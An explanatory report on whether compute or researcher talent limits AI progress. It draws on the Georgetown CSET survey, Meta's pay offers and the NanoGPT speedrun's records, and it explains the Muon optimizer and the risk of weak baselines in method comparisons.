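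Some of the efficiency also comes from shared work. Moonshot based Kimi K2 on an architecture close to DeepSeek's published V3, and both Moonshot and Z.ai use Muon, an optimizer that came out of the public speedrun. A company that starts from its competitors' tested designs does not have to repeat the experiments behind them. The result is therefore not due to any one laboratory's talent alone, although the Chinese companies' American rivals can read the same papers.

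### Whether a laboratory with few chips can lead

Copying can bring a laboratory close to the frontier but not past it, so a clear and lasting lead by a laboratory with little compute would be strong evidence that talent limits progress. The nearest case so far is Moonshot's Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that in July 2026 Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the evaluator Arena's ranking for front-end coding, which means building the visible part of websites.

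The lead was narrow in scope. A week later, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) published a joint test of K3's cyber abilities. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5. On a set of 41 software vulnerabilities, K3 never gained full control of the target program, but the best models did so for about 20. The test was preliminary and covered only one field, but it makes a general lead unlikely. With so many rankings, a good model that trails overall will probably come first in one.

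A second kind of evidence is the origin of inventions. Reasoning models are the one recent invention that Epoch AI thinks might make up for a tenfold difference in compute, and they came from OpenAI. DeepSeek followed within months with R1, which used perhaps a tenth of the compute of OpenAI's first reasoning model. If DeepSeek had come first, the case for talent would be much stronger. Inventions that work better at larger scale, such as the transformer, are also worth less to a laboratory with few chips.

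The tighter rental rules could provide a third test, since they reduce the supply of chips but not of researchers. If compute is the main limit, the lag should lengthen over the following year or so. But American companies also made distillation harder at about the same time, so a longer lag could come from either change. Tom's Hardware notes that Anthropic described stronger defences in October 2026. Comparing a laboratory that lost its rented chips with one that had already moved to Huawei's could help separate the two effects, provided that both had lost the same access to American models.

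## What researchers say and what laboratories pay for talent

The Chinese laboratories' record doesn't show how far talent makes up for missing chips, because copying would also explain much of that record. In 2022, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) asked researchers which shortages had held back their own projects, and they reported more trouble with talent and data than with compute. In 2025, Meta began offering a few researchers pay packages worth more than $100 million, so at least one company with enormous numbers of chips also considered the right people scarce.

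### The Georgetown survey

Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues (2024), in *Resource Democratization*, describe how CSET chose whom to survey. It gathered email addresses for 27,172 people at American institutions who had published in 20 leading AI journals and conferences between 2016 and 2021. Academics dominated that list, so CSET added 3,894 people from industry, found through LinkedIn. It tested the questionnaire on small samples in late spring 2022, sent out the main survey in June, and followed up with 50 people in July.

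CSET received 410 complete responses and 123 partial ones. The 2024 paper's total of more than 500 includes both, while the figure of more than 400 in CSET's 2023 report matches the complete responses alone. Gelles and colleagues don't give a response rate, but 533 responses from 31,066 addresses would be about 1.7%. The people who answered may care more about resources than those who didn't. CSET also collected 47 responses through its own networks, but adding them did not change the core results, according to the survey's public repository, *Compute Survey 2022*.

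Two thirds of those who completed the survey worked in universities and 29% in industry.

| Question | Talent | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very or extremely important to their most significant project | 90% | 52% | 51% |
| First priority if their project's budget doubled | 52% | about 20% | about 20% |
| Strongly agree that it drove AI progress in the past decade | 32% | 59% | 47% |
| Strongly agree that it will drive AI progress in the next decade | 35% | 40% | 44% |

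"Talent" means slightly different things across the questions: specialised knowledge and skills in the first row, hiring researchers, programmers or engineers in the second, and a larger number of researchers in the field in the last two. The same people put compute first when asked about the whole field's past, but put better algorithms first for the next decade. On algorithms, 53% strongly agreed for the next decade, up from 31% for the past decade.

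CSET also asked how often shortages had made respondents reject, revise or abandon a project in the previous two years. They rejected and abandoned projects more often for lack of data or available researchers than for lack of compute. They revised projects most often for lack of data, and about equally often for lack of compute and lack of researchers. Lack of compute had led 76% to revise a project at least sometimes, but 43% had never rejected a project for lack of compute.

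People who used a lot of compute answered differently. They worried more about having enough in future, more often changed their plans because they lacked it, and were more likely to make it their first budget priority. Academics with the heaviest use were the most worried group. Heavy users are probably the respondents most like researchers at frontier laboratories, so their answers matter more here than the overall result.

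### The limits of the survey

The survey took place months before the release of ChatGPT and the huge increase in spending that followed, and it covered all of AI, including robotics and computer vision. Micah Musser, the lead author of the 2023 report, considered this breadth an advantage in *To promote AI effectively, policymakers must look beyond ChatGPT*, published in The Hill. He pointed out that about 75% of the latest models in a widely used database of notable systems were language models, although far fewer than 75% of AI researchers work on them. The survey's breadth makes it more useful for national research policy than for questions about the architecture of language models.

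Researchers may also have adapted to a shortage of compute so well that they no longer notice it, an explanation Gelles and Kinoshita gave in AIhub's *Is compute the binding constraint on AI research?* (2024). Academics without much compute had already settled into fields and projects that don't need it. One respondent deliberately chose such projects and said there were several lifetimes' worth of them. The survey doesn't count a project as rejected if nobody proposed it because it was obviously too expensive.

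The question about a doubled budget is close to the one that Cunningham and colleagues propose for research managers, but many academics don't pay for chips as they use them. Of the academics, 82% used computers on their institution's premises and 46% used only those, so they may think of a budget mainly as money for staff. When CSET asked what the government could usefully provide, 325 people chose grants, 268 compute, 238 data and 148 technical staff. Self-interest could also affect the answers, since researchers benefit if others think research depends on them. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin notes in its summary of the 2023 report that CSET warned about this.

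Newer evidence from inside frontier laboratories comes from very small groups, such as the five researchers Forethought interviewed. Most of the five ranked compute as the main limit, but they were imagining a company that could hardly run short of people, so their answers don't directly contradict the survey.

### Meta's hiring contest

Companies' pay offers are a different kind of evidence, because a company that judges wrongly loses money. *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* (Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta rebuilt its AI organisation after its Llama 4 model failed. In June 2025 Meta announced a new division, Superintelligence Labs. It invested $14.3 billion in the startup Scale AI, according to Fortune (2025), and Scale AI's founder, Alexandr Wang, became Meta's chief AI officer.

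Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, personally recruited some researchers. The Star's *AI researchers are negotiating US$250mil pay packages. Just like NBA stars* (2025), reprinted from The New York Times, describes his phone call to Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old who had recently co-founded a startup. Axios' *These AI experts are getting offered boatloads of cash by Zuckerberg* (2025) gives the reported terms for Deitke and for Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the startup Thinking Machines Lab. Two newsletter articles, *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* and *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*, collect other press reports. Epoch AI compared the pay of junior researchers.

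| Who | Reported pay or offer | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Andrew Tulloch, offer from Meta | up to $1.5 billion | Axios |
| Matt Deitke, Meta | $250 million over four years, up to $100 million of it in the first | Axios |
| Ruoming Pang, who moved from Apple to Meta | $200 million over several years | *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* |
| OpenAI staff, bonuses for staying | up to $1.5 million | *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* |
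| Junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic | about $350,000 a year | Epoch AI |
| Junior researchers at DeepSeek | $100,000 to $200,000 a year | Epoch AI |

The largest figures are the least certain, since some are offers and others are maximums. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, claimed that Meta had offered his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, told employees that this was the total pay offered to some new hires, and that only a small number of leadership roles paid that much. The analyst firm SemiAnalysis claimed in July 2025 that the typical offer for the new team was $200 million over four years, about 100 times what their peers earned. Even if that is too high, Meta was clearly competing for particular people. At $50 million a year, one of them would cost as much as 140 junior researchers at OpenAI.

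Epoch AI found that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living. It concluded that the laboratories with the most compute probably also have the best talent. This makes it harder to tell whether compute or talent produces their results.

### Why high pay goes with large compute budgets

In remarks quoted by the technology writer Siegler, Zuckerberg justified the offers by arguing that a company spending hundreds of billions of dollars on compute should do whatever it takes to hire the "50 or 70" top researchers it needs. Paying 70 people $200 million each over four years would cost $14 billion, or 7% of a $200 billion compute budget.

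Suppose a laboratory lets one researcher choose 100 experiments a year, each using $1 million of compute. An average researcher finds ten useful improvements this way, and a slightly better one finds twelve. To find twelve with the average researcher, the laboratory would have to run 120 experiments and spend another $20 million. It could therefore pay the better researcher almost $20 million a year more than the average one and still save money. The same skill is worth less when the compute budget is smaller. If each experiment used only $10,000 of compute, it would be worth $200,000 a year.

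Compute also helps attract talent, because good researchers want to work where they can run many experiments. According to The Information, Zuckerberg implied that Meta could attract people by giving each researcher more compute than its competitors could.

High pay alongside high compute spending is therefore what we would expect if people and chips are complements, but it could also occur if they are substitutes, so it doesn't resolve the conflicting estimates of σ. In the CES formula with equal weights, suppose compute grows a hundredfold from a balanced start while the number of researchers stays the same. An additional researcher then adds 3.9 times as much research effort as before if σ is 0.5, which makes chips and people complements, and 5.5 times as much if σ is 2, which makes them substitutes.

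The budget shares suggest that compute limits progress more than talent does, since even extraordinary pay is small beside Meta's spending on data centres. But much of that compute will serve users, so the 7% figure is weak evidence about the balance between talent and compute within research. Meta's later results can't show what its new researchers achieved either, because Kan and colleagues report that its compute grew rapidly over the same year.

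The amount Meta paid also reflects how scarce talent is for a company, which can differ from how scarce it is for the field. When a researcher moves from OpenAI to Meta, Meta gains talent, but the field has no more researchers than before. If the researcher would have been just as productive at OpenAI, the field gains nothing, however much Meta paid.

### Headcount and judgement

The better researcher in the example works no more hours than the average one but chooses better experiments. Zuckerberg aimed to hire 50 or 70 top researchers, which suggests that Meta also cared more about skill than headcount.

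Forethought asked five researchers how much faster the experimental part of a project would go if every experiment were better designed, and they disagreed. Two expected a gain of 10% to 15%, while two others thought it could go at least twice as fast, and perhaps four or five times as fast. The fifth expected a smaller gain than from removing all bugs, which would have made experiments 1.5 to 2 times as fast.

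One sceptic argued that many researchers already choose experiments well, and that random variation in the results limits how much better anyone could do. A more optimistic researcher thought that a few experiments probably account for most of the value. If five experiments out of 100 produced 80% of the value, someone who could recognise them in advance would get that 80% with a twentieth of the compute. The two disagree about whether anyone can recognise such experiments before running them.

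Ilya Sutskever, one of AlexNet's three creators and a co-founder of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel how he judges ideas, in *Ilya Sutskever* (2025). He looks for ideas that are simple, elegant and inspired by the right features of the brain. When an idea meets all these standards, he is confident enough to continue after an experiment fails, because the cause may be a bug and he can't tell from the data alone whether to keep looking for it or give up the idea. Good judgement of this kind saves compute, but a researcher who is wrong can waste a great deal of it. Sutskever's record is impressive, but we can't tell from it how many equally confident people backed ideas that never worked.

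Sutskever also doubted that copies of himself would add much, because research needs people who think differently. His objection applies to headcount in general, and particularly to AI agents, since copies of one model would share the same judgement. The Georgetown survey can't separate judgement from headcount. Its 90% figure refers to skills and its 52% figure to hiring, and a respondent who wanted another programmer may already have had plenty of ideas.

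### Whether ideas or tests are scarcer

Sutskever believes that ideas are now scarcer than compute. He says researchers in the 1990s had good ideas but could demonstrate them only at a scale too small to convince anyone. From about 2020 to 2025, companies focused on scaling up the same recipe, which was a safer investment than open-ended research. He thinks there are now more companies than ideas.

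His main evidence is that some of the most important inventions needed little compute. AlexNet used two GPUs, and no experiment in the 2017 transformer paper used more than 64, which he equates with about two GPUs from 2025. Gundlach and colleagues' comparison supports this point, since their transformer already performed much better than the LSTM in very small runs.

But the size of a successful experiment is a poor guide to how much compute it took to find it. If 50 ideas each need 64 GPUs for a month and one of them works, the field has used 3,200 GPU-months, although the published result accounts for only 64. Patel raised a related objection, asking how a company with 50 ideas and less compute would know which was the next transformer. The transformer itself became the standard only after researchers had confirmed its advantage at larger and larger scales.

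Sutskever answered that his company, Safe Superintelligence, had enough compute to prove its ideas. The company had raised $3 billion, and he argued that larger competitors need much of their money to serve users and divide the rest among many projects. Patel countered that companies like OpenAI were thought to spend $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone. Sutskever has an obvious stake in the view that ideas matter more than compute, and nobody outside his company can yet judge the ideas it is testing.

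Most of Forethought's interviewees took the opposite view, that researchers have many ideas but too little compute to test them. One listed possible improvements to architecture, data selection, optimizers, training settings and numerical precision, and said all of them would need compute for testing. Another thought a change as large as the transformer would probably come within three to ten years and that abundant labour would speed up the search for it, which is closer to Sutskever's position.

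Much of this disagreement comes from what people count as an idea. A laboratory can have 100 plausible changes to the transformer, enough compute to test 20, and no idea for a replacement. More chips would help it refine the transformer, but someone would still have to think of a replacement. Even Sutskever accepts that compute becomes one of the main differences between companies when they all work within the same paradigm, as they would if only refinement remained.

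In *The Age of Research Is Overrated. AI Engineering Is Winning*, Rodriguez (2026) argues that this is roughly the present situation. Most leading models of 2026 still contain a transformer, often with mixture-of-experts layers, and their announced improvements come mainly from data, reinforcement learning, tools and longer context. Release notes are limited evidence because companies can keep architectural changes secret. Most of the improvements Rodriguez lists are also outside the core architecture, so they don't show that refining its details is what matters.

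### Paying for what rivals keep secret

When Patel asked how models might learn as efficiently as people, Sutskever said he had many opinions but could not discuss them, because "not all machine learning ideas are discussed freely". A company can learn ideas that others keep secret by hiring someone who already knows them.

If a leading laboratory tests ten ideas and one works, a competitor can hire one of its researchers to learn which one, and skip the other nine. If the ten tests cost $50 million, the hire saves the competitor most of that sum, and the competitor is paying the researcher partly because the laboratories don't coordinate. If the leading laboratory published its results, including the failures, the competitor would have no reason to pay for them, although it might still pay for the researcher's judgement.

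Epoch AI says that knowledge spreads between laboratories partly through researchers changing jobs and gossiping. It also suggests that news of a breakthrough is enough to help competitors, because they learn that the result is possible and start working on it. Sutskever expects this too. Epoch AI repeats a rumor that Anthropic reproduced OpenAI's first reasoning model within about two weeks of its announcement. If the rumor is true, some secrets don't last long enough to justify a four-year pay package.

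The individual cases are mixed. Pang had led Apple's work on its main AI models and presumably knew a lot that Apple had not published. Deitke's earlier work included Molmo, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit that publishes much of its research. His $250 million is therefore more likely to reflect Meta's opinion of what he would do next than the value of any secrets. Tracking pay over time could help separate the two motives. Knowledge of a rival's methods loses value as others discover them, so a premium for secrets should shrink over time after a researcher leaves the rival, while a premium for judgement should last.

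## The NanoGPT speedrun: many people refining one small model

Entrants in the NanoGPT speedrun all refine the same small language model, and every scored run uses eight H100 chips. Every record comes with its code and training logs, so anyone can learn what worked without hiring a rival's researcher. Since May 2024, entrants have cut the training time from 45 minutes to less than one, with no company or institute directing the work. The contest is probably the most detailed public record of people refining an architecture together.

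### The rules

The contest began with llm.c, a program that Karpathy and others used to reproduce the smallest version of GPT-2. Their model reached a validation loss of 3.28 after 45 minutes on eight H100s, and the researcher Keller Jordan invited others to do it faster. The reward is publicity, since Jordan offers to repost every new record.

*Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024), the contest's code repository, listed three rules in early 2025. Entrants may not change the training and validation text, which comes from a large public collection of web pages called FineWeb, or the way it is divided into tokens. They must reach an average validation loss of at most 3.28 and supply enough logs to show that this wasn't luck. They may not use certain compiler settings that save a few seconds of training but can require more than half an hour of preparation. They can change anything else, including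 the architecture, as long as the model uses no more than about 124 million weights for each token.

The first rule excludes improvements that come from changing how text is split into tokens. In January 2025, when the record was just under three minutes, one entrant reached the target in 2.77 minutes by nearly halving the vocabulary, which left the last layer with far fewer scores to calculate. Jordan listed the run as notable but did not count it as a record. The rule also prevents the contest from measuring the effect of better training data, which may account for much of the field's progress.

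### From a proposal to the next baseline

An entrant takes the current record's script, changes it and submits the result as a pull request, a public proposal to change shared code. If the entry succeeds, its script becomes the baseline that everyone else has to beat.

Three Yale students described their May 2026 submission in detail. They started from a script that took about 81.8 seconds. They built on a published observation that the output of an attention step partly repeats information the token already carries. They subtracted a share of the repeated part, with the share learned separately during training for 36 attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention step. The change took about 15 lines of code and lowered the loss slightly, which let them stop training 30 steps earlier.

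| Version, average of ten runs | Training steps | Seconds on H200 chips | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing record's script | 1,440 | 80.40 | 3.27941 |
| Same script, fewer steps | 1,410 | 78.76 | 3.28316 |
| Students' script | 1,410 | 79.85 | 3.27865 |

The second version was the fastest but missed the target. The students' version passed, though they needed ten runs to satisfy the statistical rule. Their loss varied from run to run with a standard deviation of about 0.001, so the average of ten runs had an uncertainty of about 0.0003. That average was 0.00135 below 3.28, or about four times the uncertainty. If the true average had been exactly 3.28, a result this good would have occurred by chance only about 0.14% of the time, well under the 1% that the rules allow.

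Timing needs similar care. The students saved about 0.7 seconds on rented H100s, but the starting script ran four seconds slower there than its official time, so comparing their result with the official time would have hidden the improvement. The organisers have also changed what the clock covers. When they re-timed the existing record under new rules in February 2025, it rose from 2.93 to 3.00 minutes with no change to the method.

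Each entrant in the speedrun has to improve a script that already contains the earlier entrants' changes, so the separate gains multiply to the real total. In the ablations by Gundlach and colleagues, by contrast, multiplying the separate gains overstated the combined gain. The credit for each change in the speedrun still depends on the order in which changes are added. If two improvements overlap, the second is credited only with the gain left over from the first.

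### Seventy-seven records

METR classified the records up to March 2026, using Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code to go through the submissions. METR counted 77 records by 36 contributors, who cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, making it about 31 times faster. Five of the records in Jordan's list produced almost half of that speedup, measured on a logarithmic scale.

| Record | Date | Main change | Minutes before and after | Speedup |
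|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | June 2024 | better learning rate, rotary encoding of word order | 45 → 31.4 | 1.43 |
| 3 | October 2024 | Muon optimizer | 31.4 → 24.9 | 1.26 |
| 5 | October 2024 | a new function inside each layer and three other changes | 22.3 → 15.2 | 1.47 |
| 9 | November 2024 | extra skip connections and two other changes | 10.8 → 8.2 | 1.32 |
| 12 | November 2024 | FlexAttention | 7.2 → 5.03 | 1.43 |

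These five came within the first six months and together gave a 5x speedup. The 56 records after January 2025 together gave only about 2.1x, an average of 1.3% each. In one later record, an entrant halved the number of updates for some weights. In another, the same person resized a set of scaling factors because the chips handled 64 of them faster than 56 or 72.

METR also sorted the records by where their ideas came from. Ideas that entrants took directly from a paper or library gave a 6.7x speedup, ideas they substantially adapted from existing work gave 3.0x, and ideas that originated in the contest gave 1.6x. Most of the progress therefore came from combining known methods in one program.

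Most of the inventions came late, which makes them look less productive than they were. Muon was the only one among the first 20 records, but about a third of the later records were inventions. Muon accounts for a factor of 1.26 in the inventions' combined speedup of 1.6. The other inventions account for about 1.27, roughly a third of the later speedup on a logarithmic scale. They contributed about as much per record as the borrowed ideas of the same period.

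METR also classified the records by how difficult each idea was. Tuning a setting or updating a library counted as shallow, and adapting a method in a way that needs expertise counted as moderate. Shallow and moderate records together sped up training by a factor of about 21, which leaves a factor of only about 1.5 for deep ideas and breakthroughs. But METR defined a breakthrough as new research that others have widely adopted, so a recent idea can't qualify yet. The boundary between moderate and deep is also a matter of judgement.

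The record kept falling after METR's count. In *N-gram hinted language modeling*, Brunborg (2026) reports that it was 39.9 seconds in late October 2026 and claims to have cut it to 6.7 seconds.

### Muon

Muon, which set the third record, was the only invention among the early records and has had the most influence outside the contest. It replaces the rule that updates most of the network's weights.

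The weights of a layer form a matrix, a grid of numbers that turns one list of values into another. At every step, training calculates a second matrix, the gradient, which indicates how to change each weight. Optimizers usually average recent gradients to reduce noise. The simplest ones then move the weights a small distance against that average, M. Muon first takes M apart:

M = U × S × Vᵀ

This is the singular value decomposition, which any matrix has. U and V describe a set of independent directions in which the update changes the layer, and S contains the strength of each one. If one strength is 10 and another is 1, the simplest optimizers move the layer ten times as far in the first direction as in the second. Muon drops S and uses

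update = U × Vᵀ

which keeps the directions but makes their strengths equal. Mathematicians call this orthogonalizing the matrix. One proposed reason it helps is that no direction can dominate the update and overshoot.

An exact decomposition at every step would be too slow to be useful. Muon instead scales M down to a matrix X and repeats a short calculation five times:

X ← 3.4445 X − 4.7750 (X Xᵀ) X + 2.0315 (X Xᵀ)² X

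This consists of matrix multiplications, which GPUs do very quickly. It leaves the directions alone and changes every strength s to 3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵. Two directions that start with a tenfold difference develop like this:

| Repetition | Weaker direction | Stronger direction |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.100 | 0.995 |
| 1 | 0.340 | 0.705 |
| 2 | 0.992 | 1.109 |
| 3 | 0.707 | 0.715 |
| 4 | 1.107 | 1.097 |
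| 5 | 0.712 | 0.702 |

The strengths end up between about 0.68 and 1.13, not at exactly 1. Jordan chose the three numbers to raise weak directions as fast as possible and found that this variation hardly mattered. In the speedrun, Muon needed about a third less text than the standard optimizer to reach the same loss, and each step took less than 2% longer.

Muon's origin shows how much the contest depends on outside work. The iteration it uses is decades old, and a draft paper by Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse suggested using it in an optimizer. Bernstein sent Jordan the draft, which prompted the experiments. Jordan had worked out many of the details in an earlier speedrun with small images. People disagree about whether Muon differs enough from an older optimizer called Shampoo to count as an invention.

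Others then refined Muon. A week after it first appeared, one contributor helped bring the time down from 24.9 minutes to 22.3. Jordan divided Muon's calculations among the eight chips, which saved another two minutes at the time. A year later, one of NorMuon's developers added that variant to the speedrun. NorMuon also adjusts for how noisy different parts of the update are, and with some tuning it cut the time by 1.9%, according to the times in Brunborg's list. A more accurate version of Muon's repeated calculation cut it by 0.3%.

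### FlexAttention and what followed it

The twelfth record, from November 2024, shows how an imported tool can produce a large gain and make further changes possible. The earlier script cut the text into sequences of 1,024 tokens, and the attention steps compared each token with every earlier one in its sequence. The first tokens of a sequence therefore had almost no context, even if they came from the middle of a long article.

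Longer sequences reduce this problem but require more computation. A sequence of 65,536 tokens has about 2.1 billion pairs to compare, 64 times as many as the same text cut into sequences of 1,024. Most of these comparisons are wasteful, because the sequence contains many unrelated documents and nearby tokens usually matter most. But skipping the unwanted pairs saves time only if someone writes the program to suit the chip, which used to require specialised programming for every new pattern of skipped pairs.

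FlexAttention, then a new PyTorch feature, does much of this work automatically. A researcher writes a short rule for which pairs to compare, such as "same document, and no more than 1,024 tokens apart", and PyTorch turns the rule into efficient GPU code. With that rule, the long sequence needs at most 67 million comparisons. The contributor who moved the speedrun to FlexAttention cut the time from 7.2 minutes to 5.03.

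METR described this as essentially a migration to a sophisticated library. PyTorch's developers did the difficult work, and the contest's records don't include their time or chips. Once the rule was easy to change, other entrants experimented with it. Five days later, one of them started training with a short distance limit and lengthened it gradually, which cut the time to 4.66 minutes. Another later gave some layers short limits and others long ones. In 2025 entrants replaced FlexAttention with a faster library but kept the patterns they had developed with it.

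### Late inventions

By late 2025, entrants had used up many of the known methods and were inventing more of their own. METR found no clear precedent, for example, for Paired Head Attention, the method behind the 58th record. The heads in an attention step normally process the text separately. In some layers of the speedrun model, Paired Head Attention rearranges their values so that two heads work as a pair.

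The Bigram Hash Embedding, the 62nd record, gives the network information about pairs of neighbouring tokens. A transformer normally has to use an attention step to combine "New" and "York" into a meaning that neither word has alone. The new component looks up a list of numbers for the pair and adds it to the network's internal values in each layer. Looking up a list takes much less computation than another layer would. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 2.5 billion possible pairs, too many to store, so a formula called a hash assigns each pair to one of a limited number of lists, and some pairs share a list. The contributor combined a 2017 method with ideas from DeepSeek.

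Brunborg's claimed record also uses short n-grams, which are sequences of n consecutive tokens (the pairs above are 2-grams). The technique, which Brunborg calls retrieval-augmented n-gram hints, gives the model looked-up material to help it predict. It cut the time from 39.9 seconds to 6.7, a 6.0-fold speedup, while all the earlier records since the start of 2025 had together given a 5.4-fold speedup. If the contest accepts the result, one person's idea produced a larger speedup than almost two years of shared refinement, although it built on that work.

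The 6.7 seconds are Brunborg's own figure, and the announcement alone doesn't show that anyone else has checked it. The technique may also suit this contest unusually well. A model that stops at a loss of 3.28 is still poor at predicting common phrases, which is where a lookup should help most. A large model has already learned those phrases, so it would probably gain much less.

### Muon in larger models

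Two companies have successfully used the Muon optimizer in very expensive training runs, where most speedrun methods haven't been tried. Moonshot used it for Kimi K2 and Z.ai for GLM-4.5, both released in 2025, less than a year after Muon first appeared in the speedrun.

Small training runs were enough to discover Muon, but it took larger ones to reveal a flaw in it. Moonshot found that Muon learned faster at first, but that some weights grew too large over a long run. Adding weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step, made Muon perform better than both its original form and AdamW. In the speedrun, ordinary weight decay did more harm than good, because a run of a few minutes ends before the weights become a problem. Entrants only made it work in late 2025, with a variant that skips any weight the update is already shrinking, which saved 1.3%.

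The adoption also doesn't show how large Muon's advantage is in models of that size, which requires controlled comparisons with other well-tuned optimizers.

There is some evidence on whether the other methods work in larger models. In October 2024, Jordan applied the speedrun's recipe to a model with 1.5 billion weights, about 12 times the usual size. Matching the largest GPT-2 on a test of common-sense sentence completion cost $233, compared with $576 for Karpathy's version, about 2.5 times as much. The small model's speedup was then between 3.4 and 3.8 times, so most of the gain carried over to the larger model, though the two figures are based on different measures. Jordan expects some methods not to work in larger models, particularly those that impose extra structure, such as a cap on the scores from which the model calculates its predictions.

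### About 1.6 times a year

Hans Gundlach, who led the comparison of LSTMs and transformers, also analysed the speedrun. He used AI models to estimate each record's training tokens and FLOP, and found that the speedup came almost entirely from doing less calculation. Doing the same calculation faster contributed a factor of only about 1.1. This fits well with Jordan's figures for early 2025, when training was 15 times faster than in llm.c and used 13.7 times less text.

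The factor of 1.1 probably understates the work on speed, however, because it is a net result. Three of the early records mainly made the same calculation faster, by dividing Muon's work among the chips, updating PyTorch and storing numbers at lower precision. Together they gave a speedup of 1.33. Other changes must have made the chips less efficient, for example by replacing large, regular calculations with smaller ones. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* gives rough estimates of the time saved by 16 changes made in 2025. Engineering changes accounted for 9 of the 28 seconds saved, or about a third.

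Gundlach estimated that FLOP efficiency improved by a factor of about 1.6 a year between 2019 and 2026. This is roughly the annual rate if the speedrun's 31-fold gain is spread over the seven years since GPT-2, whose design llm.c reproduced. The rate is about 6.5 times a year if the gain is spread over the 22 months the contest took. The slower rate is the better guide to progress in the field, because much of what entrants added in 2024 had been available for years.

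The rate of 1.6 is almost the same as the 1.58 a year that Gundlach's earlier study implies for models of this size between 2012 and 2023. He called the match suspiciously close, and it is at least partly a coincidence, because the earlier figure includes the switch from LSTMs to transformers, while the speedrun started with a transformer. For 2019 to 2023, which both estimates cover, his experiments imply a 2.85-fold gain and the speedrun's rate implies a 6.77-fold gain. Gundlach suggests that entrants have fitted their methods too closely to one test, but also that his experiments missed some real improvements. If they did miss some, refinements to the transformer were worth more than his earlier study found.

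Other estimates differ because they measure different things. Whitfill also found that FLOP efficiency improved 1.6 to 1.7 times a year, but estimated that training had become 707 times faster on the same hardware since the original GPT-2. That figure includes gains from lower precision and faster attention programs, which llm.c already had when the contest began. Gundlach's corresponding estimate, for cost, is a factor of about 75. He also calculated that better data, and better use of it, would raise the speedrun's gain from about 30 times to about 300 times, or 2.2 times a year. This is closer to Ho and colleagues' estimate of 2.8 times a year, but it depends on how often OpenAI repeated GPT-2's training text, which is uncertain.

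Gundlach found no speedrun method whose benefit clearly grows with scale, as the transformer's does. The gains were similar in models with 124 million and 1.5 billion weights, and slightly larger in the smaller one. Similarly, entrants in a separate track of the contest, with a model of 350 million weights, got most of their speedup by transferring the small model's methods, essentially in one step. Some other changes probably work at only one size, such as a learning rate that suits exactly this model and length of training, but the small model's records alone don't show which changes those are.

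### Chips, skill and shared code

The speedrun supports one part of the claim about refinement. A transformer from 2019 had room for a gain of thirtyfold or more without a new architecture, at least at this size. Entrants could replace the transformer, and someone built a version of the speedrun around RWKV, a network that processes text more like an LSTM. But all the record-setting entries that METR counted kept the transformer.

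But a shared baseline also makes its parts hard to replace. The Yale students tried a couple of dozen changes and found that almost every attempt to replace part of the script made it worse, because other people had spent months tuning the existing part. Their successful change added something and left the rest alone. An unfamiliar architecture would have to beat the whole tuned script at once. Shared code can also preserve mistakes. For months, the compiled program ignored one of the settings for the attention steps, and none of the human contributors noticed before an AI agent found the error.

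It is harder to tell whether progress was limited by how much people shared. Every scored run used the same number of chips, but entrants could use as many as they liked for experiments, and nobody recorded how many they used. Individual tests were cheap. At a rental price of $3.44 per chip-hour, the original 45-minute run cost about $21, and an 82-second run costs about 63 cents, not counting setup. Each record made the next round of experiments cheaper, which is similar to Davidson's argument that better algorithms would let a laboratory run more experiments on the same hardware. Even so, the costs added up. One leading contributor joked about what the project had done to his bank account, another received computing credits from Prime Intellect, and the Yale students got chips through their course.

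Skill also mattered, but professional experience wasn't always necessary. The participant who made most of the improvements in the summer and autumn of 2025 didn't work in AI and had studied language models for about six months in his spare time. He credited the contest's quick feedback, which helped him develop his skill by showing him at once whether an idea worked, and which partly made up for having no colleagues in the field.

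His arrival also ended a long pause. The record stayed near three minutes from January to July 2025, then fell by another 20% in three months. Entrants had the same public script and could rent the same chips throughout, so neither probably caused the pause. The simplest explanation for the renewed progress is that new people brought new ideas. Poor upkeep may also have contributed to the pause, since the repository's owner was inactive at one point that year and entrants had to look for the newest records among the open proposals.

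The list of records leaves out failed attempts. About a third of the Yale students' ideas failed in their first run, most of the others failed later, and the whole effort gained less than one second. If other entrants worked the same way, the 77 records took well over a thousand attempts. The rules require logs only for runs that set a record, so many entrants probably repeated each other's failed ideas.

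The main limitation is that the speedrun had no comparison group with the same chips and skills but no access to anyone else's code. Some of the 31-fold gain would have happened without shared code, because a good engineer working alone could have added the published methods that gave most of it. Prime Intellect came closest to such a comparison in 2026, when it ran AI agents on the contest's optimizer track. The agents set records by combining and tuning methods from human entries, but they could not improve on the baseline when they had to rely on their own ideas. In that test they were not allowed to build on published papers or the shared code, so the result can't separate the value of working together from the value of knowing the literature.

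## Testing published improvements in a common codebase

The speedrun's entrants borrowed most of their ideas from published papers, but papers propose many more improvements than have come into wide use. Each research group usually tests its idea in its own code, against a baseline it set up itself. Several groups have therefore implemented many of these ideas in a common codebase and retested them.

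### How a weak baseline makes a useless method look good

Suppose a researcher invents an optimizer that behaves exactly like the old one. With either of them, the time needed to train a model to a given loss depends on the learning rate:

| Learning rate | Old optimizer | New optimizer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0006 | 100 hours | 100 hours |
| 0.0012 | 70 hours | 70 hours |
| 0.0024 | 50 hours | 50 hours |
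| 0.0048 | 65 hours | 65 hours |

For the old optimizer, the researcher copies a learning rate of 0.0006 from a well-known paper. Nobody has published a learning rate for the new one, so the researcher tries all four and keeps the best. The resulting paper reports a twofold speedup, from 100 hours to 50, even though the new optimizer is no better than the old one. This can happen without cheating if the researcher spends more effort on the new method than on the old one.

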